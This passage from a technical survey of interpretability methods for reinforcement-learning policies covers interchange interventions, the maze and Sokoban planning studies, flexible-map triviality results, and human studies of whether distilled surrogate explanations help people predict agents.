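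The claim includes a hypothesis about where the policy represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not show where the detailed model represents each variable.

### A rule that matches every action and fails

Imagine an agent that has to carry a key through a door. The proposed rule is to go through if the door is open and the agent holds the key, and otherwise to wait. The agent's network has two hidden units:

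h₁ = 0.4 × door + 0.15 × key

h₂ = 0.15 × door + 0.4 × key

"Door" is 1 if the door is open, "key" is 1 if the agent holds the key, and each is 0 otherwise. The network outputs "go" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.

| State | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, key | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | Go | Go |
| Open, no key | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 | Wait | Wait |
| Shut, key | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Wait | Wait |
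| Shut, no key | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wait | Wait |

The rule's fidelity is perfect. Suppose h₁ encodes the door and h₂ the key. Take "shut, key" as the base and "open, no key" as the source, and replace the base's door value with the source's. The rule now has an open door and a key, so its action is "go". The network has h₁ = 0.40 from the source and h₂ = 0.40 from the base, which add up to 0.80, so it waits.

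Each of the two variables has 16 ordered pairs of states, which makes 32 swaps. The network and the rule disagree on six, so the accuracy is 26/32 (81.25%). This is only 6.25 points above what a network that always waited would score, because the rule's answer is "wait" in 24 of the 32 cases. In the eight cases where the rule's answer is "go", the network goes only twice. In both of those cases, the source and the base are the same state, so the swap changed nothing.

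If the weights are 0.6 and 0.05 instead of 0.4 and 0.15, the network takes the same four actions but passes all 32 swaps, so comparing ordinary actions cannot distinguish the two networks. This example follows one by Geiger and colleagues, whose network also started at 81.25%. They use swaps for training as well as testing, and one training step on a failed swap raised their network's score to 100% without changing its ordinary behaviour.

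### Variables spread over several units

A network that fails the test may still encode the variables in combinations of units. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the common remedy, which is to rotate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of them, and rotate back. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) applies the accuracy measure to these rotated swaps. A procedure called distributed alignment search learns the rotation by gradient descent, so that the swaps have the predicted effects as often as possible.

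No rotation rescues the first door network, but a more general linear map does. The combination

(0.4h₁ − 0.15h₂) / 0.1375

is exactly 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is shut, and its mirror image gives the key. If we convert the two units into these coordinates, swap the door coordinate and convert back, the network passes all 32 tests. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows invertible linear maps of this kind, so the same network fails under one common convention and passes under another. The pass also means little here. The hidden units still contain the whole input, so the map merely recovers the input, edits it and puts it back.

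### Cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study of a trained policy, swapped whole groups of activations instead of using learned maps. The policy was a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

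Mini and colleagues proposed an abstraction with one variable, the position of the cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activations that covers the maze, and 11 of them seemed to track the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from other mazes and checked whether the agent's most likely action changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

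No rule predicted which action should follow each swap, so these figures are not interchange accuracies. For many swaps, the correct result may have been no change, so 40% could be good or poor. The 11% shows that the channels also carry information other than the cheese's position.

Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels that track the cheese worked slightly better, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track it in other ways. The study leaves open what determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were right 82.4% of the time about whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removed only about four in ten of the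 errors.

### Planned moves in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent can't pull, so one wrong push may make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well without being given a model of the game. The network's memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates them three times per move.

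The abstraction gives each square two variables: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either variable can also be "never". The values form a plan when drawn as arrows on the board.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to look for these variables. For each possible value of a variable, a probe computes a weighted sum of a square's 32 numbers, and it picks the value with the highest sum. The probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes that received only the board. The decoded plans also became more accurate over five steps in which the agent had to stand still before starting, as one would expect if the network were searching for a solution.

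A probe shows that information is present, not that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the memory by adding a probe's weights w for the desired value:

new memory at a square = old memory + w.

The experiment used two types of handmade level, with 200 levels of each. In one type the agent could take a short or a long route, and in the other a box could. The edits marked the short route as "never" and put an arrow at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level using the long route. For comparison, the experiment also tested edits that used random weights of similar size.

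| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan variables clearly influence what the agent does over a whole episode. But the edits push the network towards one chosen outcome, which is a less demanding test than swapping a variable between many pairs of states and predicting every result. Most of the levels also need no long-term planning, according to a later version of *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which tests its own probes on hard levels that a greedy player cannot solve.

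Even in the best layer, about one in five box edits failed, and the decoded plans often had gaps. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. They inferred this from how the decoded plans developed, so the steps of the calculation remained unknown.

### The mechanism behind the plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for those steps in the weights of a separately trained network of the same design. They found that they could read the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 memory channels, 59 are what they call path channels. In the simplest kind, a high value at a square means that a box there, or the agent, will move in that channel's direction. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

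1. Filters that detect boxes, targets and the agent activate path channels on nearby squares, which starts short fragments of path.
2. Other filters extend the fragments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a fragment and erase it if it leads nowhere.
4. Where several directions compete at one square, the strongest suppresses the others.

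To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent take a different action, and counted how often it did:

| Edited activations | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |
| Box paths, located by a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent paths, located by a probe | 20.7% |

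The two highest scores are the least informative about planning, because they come from channels that hold only the next move and lie just before the output. The agent-path channels scored low partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to the probes putting weight on channels that correlate with the plan but don't cause the moves.

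Other experiments tested whether negative values at walls erase dead ends. Making those values positive preserved the dead ends in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in channels for imminent moves, where negative values also have other functions.

The mechanism also implies that the network takes whichever path connects first, without comparing their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the memory so that a 13-step path and a 7-step path each lacked two squares, and the network chose the longer one. A surrogate fitted to the agent's ordinary moves would probably have missed this, because the shorter path usually connects first.

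On large boards, the values in the path channels fade before a long path is complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares. Without this change, it failed on levels larger than 15 × 15. Four more networks trained from different random starts also had path channels and similar filters.

The account is still incomplete. Erasing the stored values of the path channels cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, but doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and 21 of those 37 have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues also cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan.

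### When any algorithm fits any network

The door example showed that a more flexible map can turn a failure into a pass. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map may be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for swaps between real inputs. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer preserves all information about the input and can lead to every output, and that the network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's order of steps.

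The proof works because a swap combines coordinates from two inputs, and usually no real input produces that mixture. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore assign the mixture to whichever activations make the network produce the output the algorithm specifies. With such a map, a distilled surrogate that matches all the original policy's actions would pass automatically, and the test would add no information beyond the agreement rate.

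Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% accuracy on a small network with random weights, and 100% on untrained language models in a task that involves identifying who receives an object in a sentence. Those models could not do the task, so the solution must have come from the map.

Philosophers faced the same problem in asking what it takes for a brain to implement a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that "triviality arguments" convinced many of them that a mere mapping between physical and computational states is not enough. Researchers in both fields respond by restricting which maps are allowed. A linear map cannot solve a complicated task by itself, and on language models its accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. But there is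 evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how far to restrict the maps and recommend deciding case by case.

Testing on new kinds of input also helps. The flexible map had low accuracy on test sentences with names that had not occurred in training. Ordinary held-out data is a weaker safeguard, because the maps generalised to new examples of the kind seen in training.

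The theorem casts little doubt on the maze and Sokoban results. Mini et al. and Taufeeque et al. edited channels directly, so they had no map to overfit. Bush et al. used linear probes with 160 weights, trained to predict moves rather than to make the edits succeed.

### Spurious features under linear maps

Restricting the maps does not remove every false positive. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly uses the subject's number to choose between "is" and "are". They add a unit that records the subject's gender but affects nothing. A linear map can define a coordinate that lies halfway between this unit and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping that coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes the verb, as though the model used gender to choose it. Distributed alignment search found such features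 in real language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

In the imagined case, ordinary outputs would expose the false rule, since the model writes "the woman is". The problem could be harder to notice in a control policy. Suppose a Pong network follows the ball but also records the height of the opponent's paddle without using it. The ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height, so the rule "follow the opponent's paddle" matches the network's ordinary actions. A map that links the unused record to the steering could make the rule pass the swaps too. Moving only the opponent's paddle in the image would reveal the mistake.

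### Testing distilled rules inside the network

No one seems to have run tests of this kind on distilled surrogates yet. Qian and colleagues (2026) and Wang and colleagues (2026) measured fidelity by comparing actions. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) comes closer, because it examines both rules and a causal intervention in reinforcement learning. In a game where one agent sends another a message, replacing the message while keeping the receiver's state fixed changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average. But the message is an input to the receiver, not an activation inside it, and the paper reports this experiment separately from the comparison of rules because the two answer different questions.

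*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the tests. The method keeps every candidate explanation that fits the observations, runs an intervention on which the candidates disagree, and discards those that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no permitted intervention can distinguish the remaining candidates. The researchers tried it on networks that read three-digit images in which ink colour correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images, but when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answers in 26% of cases. The method needed about 14 edits per image to determine which explanation fitted.

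The guarantee holds only if a correct explanation is among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that all the candidates relied on, some guarantees were worthless, although 20 extra random interventions exposed 69% of them. Someone who distils a policy into a tree and a formula could search in the same way for swaps where the two disagree, but both might be wrong about the network.

The state machines of Koul and colleagues would be a natural starting point, because their states come from codes inserted into the network's own memory. For a tree, each test is a candidate variable. With the four-leaf cart-pole tree, one could copy the activations that seem to encode "the pole leans right" from one run into another and check whether the push changes as the tree predicts. If the tree and the network disagree in 3% of ordinary states, about 3% of swaps would fail even when the two runs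 are identical, so only failures beyond that rate are evidence against the tree as a description of how the network chooses its push.

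## Tests of whether people can use the abstractions

A surrogate could pass every test described so far and still be of no use to the person who reads it. It may help a reader predict what the policy will do or find the policy's faults, or it may only make them feel that they understand or trust the policy, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, a tidy diagram can make a pendulum policy feel familiar to someone who can't tell which way it will push next. A reader who can predict every push may still not notice that the policy gets less reward when it swings the rod counter-clockwise.

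The main human studies measured different things:

| Study | Participants | What they had to predict | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 | The agent's behaviour in StarCraft II | Satisfaction with the explanation, trust |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | What happens a few steps later in MicroRTS | Quality of the explanation, trust |
| Qian and Zhao | 30 | The surrogate's action in Ms. Pac-Man | Trust in the surrogate |
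| *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* | 29 | The agent's next move in a rescue game | Which of two explanations helps more |

None of these studies asked people to find a fault in a policy. The only evidence that people can do this comes from researchers reading their own surrogates. For example, Delfosse and colleagues noticed that their Pong tree tracked the opponent's paddle. They had designed the method and knew the game well, so such cases show that an expert can find a fault this way, but not how often an operator would.

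### Two studies with strategy games

Madumal and colleagues tested their action influence models, which are causal models that explain an action by tracing its effects to the reward. Participants watched agents play StarCraft II and received explanations of the agents' actions from either the causal model or one of two baseline methods. The causal explanations did better overall than the baselines, but their effect on trust was not statistically significant. The abstract lists trust among the improved measures without this qualification.

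An action influence model describes the game rather than the agent's choices, but it can still help people predict a competent agent, because such an agent mostly chooses actions that work. It would be a poor guide to an agent that keeps making the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues recruited eight experts in real-time strategy games to try CausalXRL, whose graphs link quantities such as the numbers of barracks and fighters. Each expert had more than seven years of experience. They learned the rules of MicroRTS, watched a recorded game, wrote down the causal links they noticed, and compared these with the global graph. They then answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps after a given game state. In this crossover design, every expert answered questions under both conditions, with different questions in each:

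| Condition | What the expert could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| With the local graph | The causal graph for the current state, but no earlier states | 8 of 8 |
| Without the local graph | Earlier states, and Shapley values for each feature | 4 of 8 |

The same people took part in both conditions, so a difference in skill between groups cannot explain the result. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the study is too small for statistical comparisons and only illustrates trends. The totals suggest that each expert gave one answer in each condition, which would mean that four experts did better with the graph and four did equally well both times. If the graph made no difference, there would still be a one in eight chance that the four experts whose results changed would all do better or all do worse with it.

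The questions were also about what would happen in the game, which depends on the rules and the opponent as well as the agent's policy. An expert could therefore answer correctly without understanding the policy.

On average, the experts rated the local graphs above 4 out of 5 on all three trust questions, but they did not rate the alternative on the same scale. The negative arrows between Heavies and Ranged units confused one expert until the experimenter explained them. The expert then accepted them as a clear trade-off in production. But the arrows may just reflect a shared budget, so the expert's acceptance is evidence only that the interpretation is plausible.

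### Tracing a tree by hand

Qian and Zhao tested a tree that their version of SILVER had produced for a Ms. Pac-Man agent. The 30 participants all had some training in reinforcement learning. In each of four trials, they saw a game state and the tree and had to work out which action the tree selects. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked how much they trusted the tree on a five-point scale.

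One of the paper's worked examples shows what such a task involves. Feature 12 has the value 8,494, feature 4 has 531 and feature 2 has 5,753. The tree asks:

1. Is feature 12 at most 14,173? Yes.
2. Is feature 4 at most 2,305? Yes.
3. Is feature 2 at most 6,695? Yes, so the output is action 7.

Nobody knows what the tree's features mean, because a network computed them from the screen, but people can still answer the test question by comparing numbers. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree, whether or not the original policy would have done the same. The test therefore measures how easily people can trace the tree, not whether the tree helps them predict the agent.

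Qian and Zhao conclude that their method increases trust. The participants rated the tree only once, after the trials, and the study had no comparison group, so the ratings cannot show an increase.

In the ReShap paper, Qian and colleagues describe the same task with 50 participants. Their four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, as in the example above. But the ReShap tree tests feature 13 first, so nobody could have taken the first step with those values. The participants probably saw the older tree, in which case their answers are evidence about the earlier method.

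### Explanations written by a language model

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* tests more directly whether a surrogate helps people understand the original policy. The method distils the policy into a decision tree and extracts the conditions that lead to the action in the current state. A language model then uses these conditions and a description of the game to write an explanation in ordinary sentences.

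The human study used a grid world in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents explore every room before clearing any rubble, while others clear rubble as soon as they find it. The agents followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers could check explanations against the agents' real aims. The results may not carry over to a trained network, whose aims nobody knows in advance.

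Participants watched an agent and predicted its next move, then received an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from four sources:

- a language model that received the path through the tree
- a language model that received recorded states and actions instead
- a template that put the path into words without a language model
- a human expert

The next table compares the odds of a correct prediction with the first kind of explanation to the odds with each alternative.

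| Alternative | Odds with the tree path and language model |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 times as high |
| Language model with recorded states and actions | 14 times as high |
| Tree path in template wording | 18 times as high |
| Human expert | No significant difference |

Odds four times as high would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 80%. The estimates are imprecise. For the comparison with no explanation, the standard error gives a 95% range of about 1.5 to 11 for the odds ratio.

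The template contained the same tests as the language model's prompt, but it was much less useful to people. A path through a distilled tree may therefore be readable and still need an explanation. If the ratios in the table are comparable, people predicted worse with the template than with no explanation, although the researchers did not set out to test this.

Participants showed no clear preference between the two kinds of language-model explanation, although one led to far better predictions. They preferred the expert's explanations to the tree-based ones, even though both led to similar predictions. In interviews, some participants recognised that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still rated it equally good or better, because it could have been true of another agent.

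The researchers also counted the false statements in GPT-4's explanations by hand and found far fewer when the model was given the tree path. Giving it recorded states and actions sometimes led to more false statements than giving it no information about the agent's behaviour, apparently because it made fewer assumptions when it had less information.

Participants marked any statement they thought was false or illogical. Their marks were not significantly related to which statements were actually false, and the researchers conclude that people cannot reliably detect such errors. The data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. The odds of a mark were 1.6 times as high when an explanation contained a false statement, but the 95% range runs from about 0.3 to 10, so participants may have been unable to spot errors or fairly good at it.

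### Run time and size as stand-ins for a reader

Human studies are slow and expensive, and their results apply to particular users and tasks. Kohler and colleagues propose two measurements that are meant to approximate simulatability without participants. They divide simulatability into the effort of working out one action, which they estimate by how long a computer takes to calculate it, and the effort of reading the whole policy, which they estimate by its size in bytes. A large tree can do well on the first measure, because each decision uses only one path, but badly on the second.

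Run times are misleading if one policy uses fast matrix operations and another does not. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy into plain Python code that performs one operation after another. For Mountain Car, one unfolded linear policy calculates three scores from the position x and velocity v:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

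The policy takes the action with the highest score. At x = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. At v = −0.01, they are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. A person can reproduce these choices, but each choice requires six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons.

The researchers distilled existing networks into linear policies, ordinary decision trees, trees with sloping splits, and small neural networks. Of the roughly 40,000 of these surrogates, about 35,000 were for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots, and 400 for Atari games, where the input was a list of objects.

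Before unfolding, policies of the same kind scored almost the same regardless of how many parameters they had. This contradicts earlier user studies, in which a tree's size affected how easy people found it to understand. After unfolding, the scores reflected size. Trees scored as more readable than neural networks when measured by run time, but when measured in bytes, a network could score as more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

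Kohler and colleagues take this as support for their measures. The run-time result agrees with user studies that found trees easier than equations, but several of those studies concerned classifiers, not policies. The size result agrees with the researcher Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree, but that argument is not experimental evidence. Kohler and colleagues also found that the small networks with worse scores took longer to verify formally. This supports the scores as measures of complexity, but no person read any of the 40,000 policies.

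The measures also leave out things that matter to a reader. A processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.013 about as easily as it checks whether v is negative, but a person finds the multiplication harder. Feature names don't affect run time either, so a tree that tests "feature 12" can score the same as one that tests the angle of a pole. And because neither measure compares the surrogate with the original policy, a short program that does not match it can get an excellent score.

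### Does readability cost return?

The same experiments test the common belief that a more readable policy must get less reward. In the classic control tasks, the surrogates almost always matched the original networks. On the robots and Atari games, surrogates from even the best imitation method (DAgger for the robots, Q-DAgger for Atari) did worse than the networks on average. Kohler and colleagues did not test behaviour cloning on Atari.

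For each task, Kohler and colleagues ran the best surrogate of each kind for another 100 episodes. On LunarLander, simpler surrogates earned as much reward as more complex ones, up to a point, and a small neural network offered the best compromise between readability and reward. On Pong, a tree offered the best compromise, and only surrogates above a minimum level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. However, the original network also played Pong well enough, so complexity itself cannot be the obstacle, and the more complex surrogates may have been harder to fit.

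In Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 input values, no surrogate solved the task. When the researchers predicted the readability scores of good surrogates from properties of the task, the number of state variables was the most important predictor. It accounted for 81% of the total importance in predicting run time and 36% in predicting size. Readable surrogates perform worse only in some tasks, and no kind of surrogate offers the best compromise between readability and performance in every task.

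### Language models as test readers

A language model can also substitute for a human reader. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2024) ask a language model to explain a policy written as a program, and use the result to score how interpretable the program is. Kohler and colleagues describe the score as the model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. They consider the approach too slow for experiments with thousands of policies.

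A language model's output can also reflect expectations that human readers lack. In the rescue game, some states are ambiguous because both types of agent take the same action there and differ only in their next one. Without the tree path, GPT-4 did not identify the exploring agent's strategy in any of 20 explanations of such states, because it treated clearing rubble as the agent's goal. With the path, it identified the strategy in 90% of them. Its successor GPT-4o, acting as judge, ranked the tree-based explanations for this game above those based on recorded behaviour, whereas people had no clear preference. GPT-4o rated properties such as correctness and people rated helpfulness, so the two judgments are not quite comparable, but the difference is a reason to check language models' scores against those of human readers.

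### How to detect a persuasive but unfaithful surrogate

Readers judge a surrogate by whether it is clear, makes sense and fits the behaviour they have seen. A simplified surrogate can meet all three criteria and still misrepresent the policy. Suppose a Pong network follows the opponent's paddle. A surrogate that follows the ball would look sensible and could reasonably increase someone's trust in the network, but that trust would be misplaced once the opponent stood still.

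Asking people to predict the original policy in randomly chosen states would not reveal the problem. In this invented example, the surrogate agrees with the original in 95% of states:

| Participants | Correct where the two agree | Correct where they differ | Correct in random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 59% |
| Follow the surrogate exactly | 100% | 0% | 95% |

The surrogate looks like a great success in the last column, although it makes people's predictions worse in every state where it is wrong. A better study would select those states on purpose:

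1. Run the original and the surrogate on a large set of states, and choose equal numbers in which they agree and differ.
2. Randomly assign participants to see the surrogate, no explanation, or a surrogate of a different policy.
3. Ask them to predict the original policy's action and to state how confident they are, without telling them whether they were right.
4. Compare the groups separately for the two sets of states.

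If, where the surrogate and the agent's policy differ, people who saw the surrogate predict worse than people who saw no explanation, the surrogate has misled them. If they are also confident in those answers, they did not notice. The group without an explanation is necessary because the two policies often differ near a border between actions, where anyone might find the agent's action hard to predict. If the group shown the wrong surrogate trusts the agent as much as the others do, the trust ratings don't depend on whether the explanation is true.

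A similar design could test whether people can find an agent's faults. Researchers could show participants a surrogate of the maze agent from Déletang and colleagues' study, which used the floor as a cue, and ask whether the agent will still find the reward when the floor changes. They could then check the answers by running the agent.
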